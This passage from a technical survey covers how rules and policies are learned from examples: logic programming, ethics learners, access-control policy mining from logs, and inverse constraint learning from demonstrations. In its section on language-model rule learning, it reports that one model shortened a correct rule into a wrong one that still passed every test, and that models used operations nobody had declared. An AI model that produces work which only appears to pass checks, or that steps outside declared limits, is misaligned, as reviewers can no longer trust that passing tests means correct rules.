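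Rules with `not` can also refer to each other in a circle. Answer set programming (ASP) handles this by computing answer sets, which Corapi and colleagues define as assignments of true and false that satisfy all the rules in a minimal and consistent way. A program may have one answer set, several or none. *Partial Interpretations*, a page of the manual for ILASP, a system that learns such programs, describes an example with three coins. From a few observed throws, ILASP learned that a coin shows heads if it does not show tails, and tails if it does not show heads. Each coin can land either way, so the program correctly has eight answer sets. A policy of the same form, "allow unless refused, refuse unless allowed", would have one answer set that grants a request and another that denies it, so nobody could enforce it. The clinic's program contains no such circle and has exactly one answer set,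 with one verdict for each request.

### Learning from decisions that contain mistakes

Completeness and consistency are suitable requirements only if the supervisor made no mistakes. A noise-tolerant learner lets the program get some examples wrong if this makes it shorter. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that in ILASP, each example has a penalty, and a program's score is its length plus the penalties of the examples it gets wrong. ILASP chooses the program with the lowest score. The program must get right any example that has an infinite penalty.

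On the clinic's ten cases, counting each head and each condition as one unit of length, three of the candidates score as follows:

| Program | Length | Cases it gets wrong | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 2 | 4 and 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Assigned, or any emergency | 4 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Assigned, or a doctor in an emergency | 5 | None | 5 | 5 |

The learner drops the emergency clause and treats both emergency approvals as errors when the penalty is 1, but keeps the clause when the penalty is 2.

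Such a score cannot distinguish rare exceptions from clerical mistakes. The clinic could give emergency cases an infinite penalty, but someone would first have to know which unusual decisions were policy and which were mistakes. A finite penalty works best where people have an independent reason to trust one record more than another, such as a second supervisor's signature.

### Repairing the rules of a file-sharing community

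Corapi and colleagues applied ILP to institutions whose existing rules are faulty. The institution's designer describes a use case, which is a sequence of events and its intended outcome, and the learner proposes rule changes that produce that outcome.

Their case study is a community whose members each hold blocks of a file. After downloading a block, a member must share one before downloading again, but VIPs may download freely. The designer began with six revisable rules and one use case of seven observed events: a start signal and six downloads. Only the last download should count as a violation, because a member called Alice makes it without having shared a block since her first download. The initial rules had three defects. The rule that ends permission after a download made no exception for VIPs. Because of a typing error, another rule recognised a download only when a member downloaded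 from themselves. No rule defined misuse, the offence for which a member loses the power to download.

To repair the rules, the system first rewrites each one so that a learner can mark any of its conditions as deleted or attach an exception to the rule. ILP then learns which conditions to delete and which exceptions to add, and the system translates the result back into ordinary rules. The system prefers the repair that satisfies the use case with the fewest edits.

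The first repair added the VIP exception correctly, but it deleted the condition containing the typing error, which took one edit fewer than correcting it. This satisfied the use case but also produced unwanted violations at every moment, because the designer had ruled out only particular violations. After the designer ruled out all the others, a new run corrected the typing error and added a seventh rule, which defines misuse. Computing the final result, with two rules revised and one added, took 23 seconds on a desktop computer.

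Corapi and colleagues prove that their learner finds a solution whenever the declared language contains one, and that the repairs converge on the intended rules if the set of use cases is complete, which they call an ideal case. The designer supplied the predicates, was responsible for the mode declarations, wrote the use case, chose among the proposed repairs and noticed that the first repair was wrong. The evidence is one small example for which the researchers knew the right answer, so it shows that the procedure works as described but not how often it would find a fault in a real institution's rules.

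### Judging customer-service answers

Companies' codes of conduct ask for honesty and empathy without stating what these require in a given conversation. Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2020), in *Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents*, tried to learn the missing detail for a customer-service chatbot. A trainer enters questions and answers, and people competent in the field judge whether each answer is ethical. The learner, ILED, revises its rule whenever a new case contradicts it. The published example has five cases:

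| Case | Makes a product claim | Has a verified certificate | Verdict | Learned rule after the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Unethical | Every answer is unethical |
| 2 | Yes | No | Unethical | Unchanged |
| 3 | No | Yes | Not unethical | Unethical without a certificate |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Not unethical | Unchanged |
| 5 | No | No | Not unethical | Unethical with a claim and without a certificate |

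From the bad answers alone, the learner produced only a rule that rejected every answer. The rule's two conditions came from cases 3 and 5, which were both acceptable answers. The final rule is sensible and easy to explain to a customer, but the designers had declared only two properties, which can combine in four ways, and the five cases cover all four. The rule therefore summarizes verdicts already given, and no unseen combination is left to test it on.

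An earlier example from the same project had six cases and three hand-chosen predicates: whether an answer lacks supporting evidence, spreads a false belief or exploits emotions. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, write that it is unethical to manipulate customers by provoking fear or rage. But their fourth case, an answer that exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, is labelled "not unethical". After that case, the learned rules prohibit spreading false beliefs and making unsupported claims but do not mention emotions. Either the label is wrong or the predicate is too coarse to separate manipulation from ordinary advertising, and the learning algorithm cannot determine which. They mention only a small set of examples for their experiment and report no accuracy figure.

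### Principles from ethicists' judgments

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, learn which of two actions is ethically preferable. Their system, also called GenEth, describes each action by how far it satisfies or violates several duties, on a scale of whole numbers. A case is the difference between the two actions. If Δ*dᵢ* is the amount by which action *a*₁ does better than *a*₂ on duty *i*, a principle has the form

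*p*(*a*₁, *a*₂) ← (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,₁ and … and Δ*dₙ* ≥ *vₙ*,₁) or (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,₂ and …) or …

where each *v* is a minimum that the system learns. It starts with minimums so low that every action counts as preferable to every other. It then raises them until the principle no longer endorses any choice the ethicist rejected. If this also excludes a choice that the ethicist endorsed, it adds another alternative after an "or".

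One of their examples asks when a car should take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist prefers to leave the driver in charge, which scores 2 higher than taking control on respect for the driver's autonomy and the same on preventing a collision and staying in lane. The system learns that an action is preferable if its autonomy difference is at least −1. In the second case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane for no visible reason. Taking control is preferable, but its differences are +2 for staying in lane and −2 for autonomy, so the first principle wrongly rejects it. The new principle accepts an action if its lane difference is at least 1, or if its lane and autonomy differences are both at least −1. After six cases, the principle had five alternative conditions and covered five duties.

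An ethicist supplied the features, their degrees and the verdicts in a dialogue with the program, GenEth. When two cases have identical descriptions but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicist must name a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale. The clinic could do the same if the supervisor treated two requests differently even though they matched in all four columns.

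To test their principles, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions from four domains. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority never disagreed with it on any question. But 60% of the questions were cases from which the system had learned, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that person's answers, agreement was 95 of 112, or about 85%. Anderson, Anderson and Armen report that an earlier system, MedEthEx, needed only four training cases to learn a principle that covered the other 14 of 18 combinations of three duties.

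Because the driving principle is explicit, a reader can find a flaw that the ethicists' test missed. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it does better at staying in lane. Under another, an action is preferable if it does better at preventing imminent harm. Neither clause has any other condition. Suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid a pedestrian and the car's controller would have stayed in it. The principle then ranks taking control above leaving the driver in charge, and also the reverse. None of the six training cases set those two duties against each other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases can't cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, and expect further cases to refine the principle.

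### The price of hand-chosen predicates

Readable rules help people. Dyoub and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants could not work out a relational concept from the data but applied it correctly once they had the definition an ILP system had produced.

How much the learner contributes is less clear. According to Cropper and Dumančić, one of ILP's strengths is that it often generalises from a single example, because background knowledge makes up for scarce data. In the normative applications, that background came from people who already had a good idea of the answer. Once someone has declared that product claims and certificates are the two things that matter, very little is left to learn. Learning from so few cases is therefore weak evidence that ILP could recover a policy nobody understands yet.

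Logical rules can be applied exactly only after somebody has established the facts. A hospital's software can check whether a doctor is on the rota. But whether an answer "exploits emotions", or how many points an action earns for respecting autonomy, is a judgment, and two people who apply the same clause may reach different verdicts because they describe the case differently. If a rule is to be enforceable, its predicates need as much scrutiny as its clauses.

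### Language models that propose and logic that checks

Since 2025, researchers have used language models to generate candidate predicates or entire rules, which designers previously wrote by hand. A logic engine then tests each candidate on the examples.

In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models invent predicates for learning nine types of poker hand, such as one pair or a straight, from examples. The researchers disguised hands as trains, cards as cars, suits as shapes and ranks as loads so that the models could not just recall the rules of poker. A model saw five positive and two negative examples and proposed a predicate. Prolog, a logic programming language, ran the predicate on sample cases and returned the result for each, and the model had up to three rounds to improve it. Aleph, an established inductive logic programming system, then learned the rule.

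Aleph alone learned none of the nine concepts when it could refer only to "some card in the hand". A pair requires two different cards of the same rank, and Aleph had no way to express "different". If each card had a fixed position, it learned six of the nine, but needed ten clauses for one pair, one for every two positions. The models' invented predicates closed this gap. Over seven models, with 45 trials each, the share of trials that ended in exactly the right rule was:

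| Method | Right rule found |
|---|---|
| Invented predicates without any check | 58% |
| The model criticises its own predicates | 73% |
| Prolog tests the predicates | 80% |

Self-criticism lowered one model's success from 62% to 49%, which is a good reason to test rules on actual cases instead of relying on a model's own evaluation. Much of the gain from Prolog depended on reusing predicates from earlier tasks; without this, success fell from 80% to 67%. The invented predicates had meaningful names such as `has_duplicate_rank`, where older systems produced labels like `inv_1`. However, all the results come from a single game with known rules and clean labels, and institutions rarely have either.

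Benterki and colleagues have a language model write whole rules. Their system, ALBI, prompts the model for three candidate programs at a time, runs each in Prolog, and gives the model the examples that each program wrongly covered or missed. On 30 standard tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved every task, as did Popper. The language models needed 1.4 to 1.7 rounds on average, compared with 6.8 for Popper, but they took longer, between 334 and 1,632 seconds per task compared with Popper's 82.

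To test whether the models were guessing from informative predicate names such as `parent`, Benterki and colleagues replaced all predicate names with labels such as `p1`. The models still solved every task, in 1.9 to 2.6 rounds. Meaningful names thus speed up the search but are not necessary, at least when the examples contain no errors. Popper still has an advantage because it searches its whole language, whereas a model may miss the right rule without any sign that it has done so.

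*Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses Popper to learn a compact table of which relation results from combining two others, then uses that table to check a language model's reasoning step by step.

In ALBI, the models sometimes used operations that nobody had declared, such as a test for whether two things are different. This helped them solve puzzles, but it means that the mode declarations no longer limit what a rule may contain. An organisation that has decided never to use a certain attribute would have to check every proposed clause for it.

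The other result comes from a step where ALBI prompts the model to shorten a working program. On a task with no negative examples, GPT 5.4 Pro shortened a correct rule into an incorrect one that still passed every test. On the clinic's original eight cases, the same step could shorten "a doctor in an emergency" to "an emergency", and Prolog would report no errors.

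## Mining permission rules from access logs

Access-control software enforces a rule on every request as soon as someone loads it, including any mistake the rule contains. Policy miners are programs that infer these rules from a log of who used what and a table of facts about the people and resources. They usually produce an attribute-based access control (ABAC) policy, which grants or denies requests based on those facts instead of a list of names.

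Xu and Stoller write a rule as a condition on the user, a condition on the resource, a set of operations, and a constraint that links user and resource. One of their rules lets people who work on a project read, or ask to work on, any non-proprietary task in that project if they have the required expertise. The condition on the resource is that it is a non-proprietary task, and the constraint is that the task belongs to a project the person works on and that the person has the expertise. Because the constraint doesn't specify a particular project, the rule covers every project, including those that don't exist yet.

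### Permissions without a precedent

Suppose the clinic has ten staff members and 20 patient records, so there are 200 possible reader-record pairs. Staff work in five teams of two, and each team looks after four patients. Over a month the log shows 12 of the 200 pairs, and in all 12 the reader and the record belong to the same team. The rule "staff may read their own team's records" covers all 12, but it allows 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 pairs, 28 of which don't appear in the log.

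Those 28 grants are over-assignments. An under-assignment is a logged use that the inferred policy would deny, and the team rule has none. A policy that listed the 12 logged pairs by name would have neither, but it would stop staff from reading their own patients' records if they had not opened them that month.

Whether a miner should tolerate over-assignments depends on its input. *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies* (Xu and Stoller, 2013) uses access lists, which record every permission that people hold, so a rule that grants anything more is wrong and the algorithm rejects it. A log is only a partial record, so the same standard would reject the team rule and almost any other general rule. Xu and Stoller's algorithm for logs therefore accepts over-assignments but lowers a rule's score for them. Because the log contains only positive examples, it can't show which of the 28 grants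 are mistakes.

### From a log entry to a rule

Xu and Stoller illustrate their method with three log entries from a university. A professor added a score to a course's gradebook and also read scores in it, and the course's teaching assistant added a score. The university's data lists both of them as teaching the course. The miner works as follows:

1. It picks a log entry that no rule covers yet as a seed, here the professor adding a score. It then lists the relations between this person and this gradebook: they belong to the same department, and the person teaches the gradebook's course.
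2. It builds two candidate rules from the seed. One includes everyone who performed the same operation and has the same relations to the gradebook, so it lets professors and students add scores. The other includes everything the professor did with the gradebook, so it lets professors add and read scores.
3. It generalises both candidates by replacing particular values with relations. "Teaches course 601" becomes "teaches the gradebook's course".
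4. It picks new seeds until the candidates cover the whole log. Here two candidates are enough.
5. It tries to merge candidates. A merged rule would let students who teach the course read scores, but no entry shows the assistant doing so, and the miner discards the merged rule.
6. It simplifies the candidates by dropping conditions. The professors' rule loses its conditions on position and department. It now covers everything in the other candidate, which the miner deletes.
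7. It repeatedly selects the remaining candidate with the highest quality, until the selected rules cover the log.

The resulting rule lets anyone who teaches a course add and read scores in its gradebook, exactly as in the university's original policy. The assistant can therefore read scores. Step 5 left out this permission for lack of evidence, and step 6 added it without any new evidence. The permission happens to be correct, but the log could look the same at a university where assistants may enter scores but not read them.

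Administrators can name attributes that the miner must never drop from a rule, since a rule without them might give the wrong people access when new staff or resources arrive.

### The price of an over-assignment

Finding the best policy is NP-hard, as Xu and Stoller showed for access lists, so the miner relies on scores to guide its search. A candidate rule's score is

quality = (*N* / *s*) × (1 − *w* × *O* / *G*)

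Here *N* is the number of logged permissions that the rule covers but no previously selected rule does, and *s* is the rule's size, counted in values, operations and constraints. *G* is the number of permissions the rule grants, *O* is the number of over-assignments among them, and *w* is the penalty. In their experiments, Xu and Stoller set *w* to 5*c* − 1.5, where *c*, the log's completeness, is the share of all real permissions that appear in it. The penalty rises with *c* because a granted permission that is missing from the log is more likely to be a mistake when the log is more complete.

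The team rule has one operation and one constraint, so its quality is (12 / 2) × (1 − *w* × 28 / 40). A rule for one person, one record and one operation covers a single logged pair and has no over-assignments, so its quality is 1/3 for any *w*.

| Assumed completeness | Penalty *w* | Team rule | Rule for one named pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 6.0 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.8 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.33 |

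The team rule is far better if the log is half complete and worse if it is 60% complete. But completeness depends on the policy that the miner is meant to infer. If the team rule is right, the log shows 12 of 40 permissions and is 30% complete, but if the clinic permits only 15, it is 80% complete. Xu and Stoller found that a rough estimate was good enough in their tests. When the true completeness was 80%, guesses between 70% and 90% changed the accuracy of the mined policies by at most 0.04.

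A second score, for the policy as a whole, is the sum of its size, its over-assignments per user, and a count of its under-assignments weighted by how often people used them. Because some logged uses may be improper, the miner can also leave out rules of very low quality and report the log entries behind them as suspected errors for an analyst to check.

Xu and Stoller tested the method on artificial logs generated from known policies. They measured similarity between the mined and original policies as the number of permissions both grant divided by the number at least one grants. The miner rebuilt all four handwritten policies exactly from complete logs, while Progol, the established ILP system, scored between 0.37 and 0.93. Average similarity was 0.95 when the logs were 60% complete, compared with 0.6 for a policy that copies the log. Fewer than 3% of the mined permissions were absent from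 the original policy. These are good results, but the original policies were written in the miner's own rule language, so the miner could always express the correct policy.

### Rhapsody and sparse logs

Real logs can be much less complete. Cotrini Jimenez (2019), in *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining*, calls a log sparse if it contains less than 10% of all possible requests, including those the policy would refuse. The clinic's log is sparse because it contains only 12 of the 200 possible pairs, even if those 12 are 30% of what the clinic permits.

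Many miners score a rule by its confidence, the share of the requests it covers that the log shows as granted. Cotrini Jimenez describes an imaginary company in which 75% of French staff and 67% of engineers have requested and received a certain permission. The rule that admits all French staff has the higher confidence. But no French technician has ever requested the permission, so the rule would grant it to all of them based on other people's requests.

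His miner, Rhapsody, uses a measure called reliability. It calculates the confidence of the rule and of every narrower version that covers at least *T* requests, and takes the lowest:

Rel(*r*) = min Conf(*r* and *r*′)

where *r*′ is any extra condition that leaves at least *T* requests. The rule for French staff scores 0 because of the technicians. The rule for engineers scores 0.5, since half of the American engineers have the permission and all of the French ones do.

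In the clinic, the team rule grants 40 pairs, eight for each team. If the teams' shares of the 12 logged pairs are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, the rule's reliability with *T* = 8 is 2/8, or 0.25. If one team was away for the month and the others account for 4, 3, 3 and 2, the reliability is 0. A miner that required reliable rules would then need a separate rule for each of the four active teams, and the fifth team would have no access when it returned.

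Rhapsody first finds all rules that cover at least *T* possible requests. It keeps those that reach a chosen minimum reliability and cover no recorded refusal, then removes any rule that has a shorter equivalent. Cotrini Jimenez proves that the output contains exactly the rules that meet these conditions. The search grows exponentially with the number of attributes, which in practice limits Rhapsody to fewer than about 20 attributes.

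On logs from Amazon and ETH Zurich, Rhapsody's policies allowed over 80% of the legitimate test requests in most cases, while policies from Xu and Stoller's miner allowed almost none. The usual test hides some log entries from the miner and checks whether the policy decides them correctly. It would miss the French technicians, who appear in no log entry. Cotrini Jimenez therefore also penalises a policy for granting permissions that don't appear in the log. This catches unsupported grants but also penalises correct permissions that nobody has used yet.

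He defends this caution by pointing out that people complain when they are wrongly refused access, whereas a wrong grant can go unnoticed for years. That policy is sensible in an office, but in a clinic a patient may need treatment before a complaint can get the refusal corrected.

### Rules from clusters

*An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (Karimi, Aldairi and colleagues, 2020) clusters similar granted requests before looking for rules. It uses k-modes, an algorithm that groups records by their most common values. Each cluster should correspond to one rule.

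The method then compares each cluster with the whole log. Suppose nurses made 90% of the requests in a cluster but only 40% of those in the log. The difference of 50 percentage points exceeds the threshold, typically 20 to 30 points, so "nurse" becomes a condition of the rule. If payment was the purpose of 1% of requests in the cluster but 35% in the log, "not for payment" becomes another condition. The method finds relations, such as a shared department, in the same way. A condition that held for most requests in the cluster becomes a requirement for all of them, so the 10% that did not come from nurses would be denied unless another rule allows them.

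Two repair steps follow. The first compares rules that share more than half of their elements and deletes one if doing so improves the policy. The second applies the whole extraction method to the policy's mistakes. Patterns among wrongly refused requests show which conditions to remove or which rules are missing, and patterns among wrongly allowed requests show which conditions to add.

Karimi and colleagues measure success with the F-score, which combines the share of a policy's approvals that are correct with the share of correct approvals that it finds. On complete artificial logs, their policies scored between 46% and 91%. On one of two Amazon logs, their 20 rules had an accuracy of 94% and an F-score of 97%, compared with 84% and 91% for Rhapsody's 1,055 rules. But this log contains about 30,000 approvals and only 1,897 refusals, so a policy that allowed everything would also score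 94% and 97%. The other Amazon log is a better test because it contains about 36,000 approvals and 34,000 refusals. On that log, their 24 rules were 98% accurate, while Rhapsody's 466 rules were 71% accurate.

### Deny rules and the default of refusal

All of these miners produce only permissions, and any request that no permission covers is refused. The order of the rules therefore doesn't matter, and adding a rule can only expand access. A condition such as "not for payment" narrows the permission that contains it, but another permission may still give the same nurse access for payment.

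A deny rule can block a request that a permission would allow. According to *A Decision Tree Learning Approach for Mining Relationship-Based Access Control Policies* (2019), Iyer and Masoumzadeh developed the first ABAC miner to produce such rules, in 2018. Suppose the clinic forbids everyone to open sealed records. A team member's request for a patient's sealed record now matches both a permission and a denial, so the policy also needs an order of precedence, as Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati note. If denials take precedence, the record stays closed. If permissions do, the deny rule has no effect, because the default already refuses any request that no permission covers.

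Deny rules need their own evidence, and access logs contain little of it because people generally request only what they expect to get. Cotrini Jimenez notes that the few recorded refusals come mostly from human error, so they give little idea of what an intruder would try. If a mining algorithm treated everything absent from the log as forbidden, its deny rules would override any permission that an administrator later added for a legitimate but unusual case.

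### Rules that managers can read

In March 2026 Kumar and colleagues tested LANTERN, their system that mines rules with a modified version of Xu and Stoller's algorithm and explains them to managers. On artificial logs from an attribute-based system, the rules covered every logged permission once the log had about 600 to 800 entries. On logs from a simulated older system, in which each resource had its own list of users, coverage levelled off at 80–89%. Kumar and colleagues attribute the uncovered permissions to individual grants that follow no pattern. However, coverage does not measure over-assignments, so a policy that allowed everyone everything would also reach 100%.

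When a language model was given the raw log directly, its coverage fell sharply beyond about 500 entries. With 10,000 entries it produced no rules, while the mining program finished in 12 seconds.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote prose explanations of the formal rules, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded how accurately they described each rule. Stronger models have since replaced both. Accuracy averaged 96% to 99.8% for sets of eight or more rules, but 90% for a set of three, because the explanation merged two overlapping rules into one. A manager who approved that explanation would have approved a different policy from the one the software enforces. No managers took part in the evaluation, so it doesn't show whether they would understand the explanations or notice such an error.

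### Drafting permissions from cloud activity

Cloud services make this kind of mining practical because they record nearly everything their users do. Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps these records in CloudTrail. Another AWS tool, IAM Access Analyzer, can draft a policy from the recorded activity of a user or program, and an administrator then edits the draft before putting it into force.

Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, tested a policy miner on 4.7 million CloudTrail events from 38 people at a software company over 16 months. The miner scores each candidate rule by the share of log entries it covers among those not yet covered by other rules, plus a weighted bonus for granting few unused permissions. Sanders and Yue mined a policy from one period and tested it on what people did next, which is closer to real use than testing on randomly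 hidden entries because jobs and habits change. Policies mined from 30 days of activity allowed more of the later actions than simple role-based policies built from 120 days.

In this evaluation, a permission is excessive if nobody used it during the test period. At one setting, the policies granted about 5% of the unused combinations of attribute values. That small share still amounts to roughly 25 million unused combinations, because there were 510 million possible ones.

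### Why use is weak evidence of entitlement

The company in that study let every user do everything, so its log showed what 38 people did but not what anyone had decided they should be able to do. A policy mined from that log describes the users' habits. Enforcing it may still be a good way to reduce the damage a stolen password can do.

Even when a real policy exists, the software may enforce it wrongly. Cotrini Jimenez describes a small organisation that wants each employee to have exactly their own department's permissions. By mistake, its software gives Bob a permission from another department and withholds one that Charlie should have. If both try to use these permissions, the log will show that Bob's request was granted and Charlie's was refused. A miner that reproduces both decisions has perfect accuracy on these log entries, but the rules it produces repeat the software's mistakes.

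Counting how often people use a permission doesn't solve this. If Bob uses the extra permission every day, it looks well established, while a doctor's single emergency access to another team's record looks like noise. Job changes can also cause errors. If a nurse changes teams halfway through the month and the miner looks up only the current team, the nurse's earlier requests all seem to cross team boundaries, and the miner may infer that staff can read other teams' records. Xu and Stoller address this by using the facts that were true at the time of each request.

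A mined policy also shapes the next log. Sanders and Yue propose mining again at regular intervals so that the policy keeps up with changes in people's work. But once a policy is in force, staff can no longer use the permissions it left out. If the log records only successful requests, those permissions won't appear in it, and the next round of mining will leave them out again.

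## Inferring prohibitions from what skilled actors avoid

An observer who knows people's goals as well as their actions can sometimes infer what they were forbidden to do. Suppose a nurse at the clinic often needs blood-test results. The nurse could open the laboratory's files on the ward computer, which takes a minute, or phone the laboratory and wait for someone to read out the result. If the nurse knows both options and is in a hurry but phones every time, a rule probably forbids nurses to open those files.

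Researchers call this kind of reasoning inverse constraint learning and have developed it mostly for robots. It requires demonstrations by a competent actor, a model of the options open to them, and a reward function, which scores each course of action by how well it serves the actor's goal.

### How a prohibition explains a detour

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a calculation. A trajectory ξ is a sequence of situations and actions, such as one complete way of getting a test result, and R(ξ) is its reward. If C is the set of prohibitions in force, the probability that the actor follows ξ is

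P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C) if C permits ξ, and 0 if C forbids it

Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all permitted trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The actor usually takes better trajectories, sometimes takes worse ones, and never takes a forbidden one.

If the short route's reward is 0.85 higher than the long route's, an unconstrained nurse takes the short route with probability 0.7 and the long one with probability 0.3. Ten demonstrations that all take the long route then have probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻⁶. If a rule forbids the short route, only the long one is left, so the same ten demonstrations have probability 1. The prohibition makes the observations about 169,000 times more likely.

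The probability that the prohibition exists depends on both that ratio and how plausible the prohibition was beforehand. Scobee and Sastry treat all sets of prohibitions as equally plausible beforehand, so they choose the set that makes the demonstrations most likely. An observer who initially gave this ban only one chance in 1,000 would now consider it about 170 times more likely than no ban, as long as no other explanation is possible.

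Forbidding trajectories with a total probability of *p* multiplies the probability of each remaining trajectory by 1/(1 − *p*). The best prohibition therefore rules out the most expected behavior without ruling out anything the demonstrators did.

### Adding prohibitions one at a time

Taken literally, this criterion would forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only simple prohibitions, each of which rules out one state, one action or one feature of the environment. Their algorithm adds them one at a time:

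1. It predicts behavior under the prohibitions accepted so far, and calculates what share of the predicted trajectories each candidate would rule out.
2. It discards every candidate that a demonstration violates, and picks the remaining one with the largest share.
3. It measures how much closer this candidate would bring the predictions to the demonstrations. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
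4. If the improvement is above a threshold, it accepts the candidate and returns to step 1. Otherwise it stops.

In the nurse's case, forbidding the short route reduces the divergence from 1.20 to 0. This reduction is well above the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main examples. The only other candidate rule would forbid phoning, which the nurse does, so the algorithm stops after forbidding the short route.

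The threshold also determines which prohibitions the algorithm can miss. Ruling out a share *p* of the predicted behavior reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − *p*), so a threshold of 0.1 excludes any prohibition that would rule out less than about 9.5% of that behavior. Suppose the nurse could also walk to the laboratory, and the three probabilities are 0.70 for opening the files, 0.28 for phoning and 0.02 for walking. Once the algorithm has forbidden opening the files, it predicts walking 6.7% of the time. Forbidding walking as well would reduce the divergence by only 0.07, so the algorithm stops. It would also stop after a thousand phone calls without a single walk, because the divergence depends on how often each route occurs in the demonstrations, not on how many demonstrations there are. If walking were allowed, such a run would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

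Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found most of the prohibitions but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, which the agents would hardly ever have done anyway because the goal lay to the right. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm matched the demonstrations closely, but many of the prohibitions it inferred were false.

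They also learned a reward function from people crossing an empty space, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the same floor. From the paths alone, the algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle, but it marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three that were free.

### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

Scobee and Sastry's method requires every demonstration to comply. If the nurse opens the laboratory's files even once, the algorithm can no longer infer the ban. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) handles occasional violations. It considers a newcomer who doesn't know the norms of a society of software agents. Much of the earlier work inferred norms from sanctions, which are rare where nearly everyone complies.

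Their method relies on a plan library, a shared list of the ways to break each task into smaller ones. For each sequence of actions it observes, the newcomer's program does the following:

1. It works out which plan the agent was following, much as a parser works out the grammar of a sentence.
2. It records every step of that plan as possibly obligatory and definitely not prohibited.
3. It generates all the other plans that lead from the same starting point to the same goal. Any step that occurs in one of these but not in the observed plan is possibly prohibited.
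4. It deletes possible obligations that the agent did not fulfil and possible prohibitions that the agent broke.

Oren and Meneguzzi give the example of a ban on passing through London. If someone travels from Aberdeen to Paris by another route, the program records passing through London as possibly prohibited. In this basic version, a single later trip through London removes the prohibition for good.

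The extended version counts the observations that support each candidate norm and those that contradict it. It accepts the norm if the first count divided by the second exceeds a threshold. If 95 travellers avoid London when they could have gone that way and five go through it, the ratio is 19, so the method would accept the prohibition at a threshold of 10. But an unpopular airport could produce the same ratio as a ban that 5% of travellers ignore.

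Unlike Scobee and Sastry's formula, these counts don't depend on how attractive the avoided plan was, so avoiding a slow, expensive route counts as much as avoiding a fast, cheap one. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost can produce false prohibitions. Apparent obligations may also be conventions, or steps for which the agents had no alternative. A real ban that blocks every road to a place can also make the place itself look forbidden when it isn't, because nobody goes there.

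The experimental evidence is slight. Oren and Meneguzzi devote one paragraph to an unpublished test on a simulated road network, which used a simpler version of the method that ignored the context of each norm. When all drivers complied, this version identified the places and maneuvers that were forbidden or required, but it also produced many false obligations when it had few observations. Oren and Meneguzzi report no figures and no test of the version that tolerates violations.

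### Prohibitions inside a neural network

A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so an algorithm can't check every state. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2020) replaces the list of prohibitions with a neural network that scores each combination of state and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted).

Training alternates between two steps. First, a simulated agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible while avoiding whatever the network scores low. Then the training program adjusts the network to raise the scores of what the demonstrator did and lower the scores of what the agent did. Behavior that earns extra reward but that the demonstrator never shows ends up with a low score. An additional term pushes all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

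In one test, the researchers forbade a simulated four-legged robot to enter the area where its *x* coordinate was below −3. Moving backwards into that area was the easiest way to earn reward. Agents trained with the researchers' method and with a rival method adapted from imitation learning both performed as well as the demonstrator. The two methods differed when the researchers transferred the learned prohibitions to a robot of another shape and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. With the rival method's prohibitions, these robots never entered the forbidden area but earned less reward than robots that ignored the rule, apparently because the prohibitions were far too broad. Perfect compliance in a test is therefore weak evidence that an inferred prohibition is correct.

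The true rule in this experiment is just *x* ≥ −3, but the network stores what it has learned as numerical weights. The robot's state consists of 113 numbers, and plotting the scores for two of them at a time doesn't show whether the boundary is at −3 or −2.5, or whether it shifts when the robot raises a leg. Software can use such a network to enforce a rule, but nobody can tell the people subject to that rule what it forbids.

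### Rules about order

The network, like Scobee and Sastry's lists, checks each step separately. Neither can express the rule that a nurse may open a record only after the patient has consented, unless someone adds past consent to the description of the current state. Temporal logic can express such rules with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns temporal-logic formulas from demonstrations in repeated rounds. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of formulas, swaps parts between them, makes random changes and keeps the best. A formula scores higher if it rejects more trajectories from earlier simulated agents, but it scores zero if it rejects any demonstration, and long formulas lose points. A new agent then learns to maximize reward subject to the highest-scoring formula, and its trajectories are added to those the next formula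 should reject. After a few rounds, the program returns the formula whose agent behaves most like the demonstrator.

In one task, a robot had to stay away from red regions at all times, and from blue regions until it reached a green one. From 20 demonstrations the program learned a close match, in which each number is a distance to the nearest region of that color:

```
True:     always(red > 0.2) and (blue > 0.25 until green < 0.08)
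Learned:  (always(red > 0.205) and blue > 0.267) until green < 0.081
```

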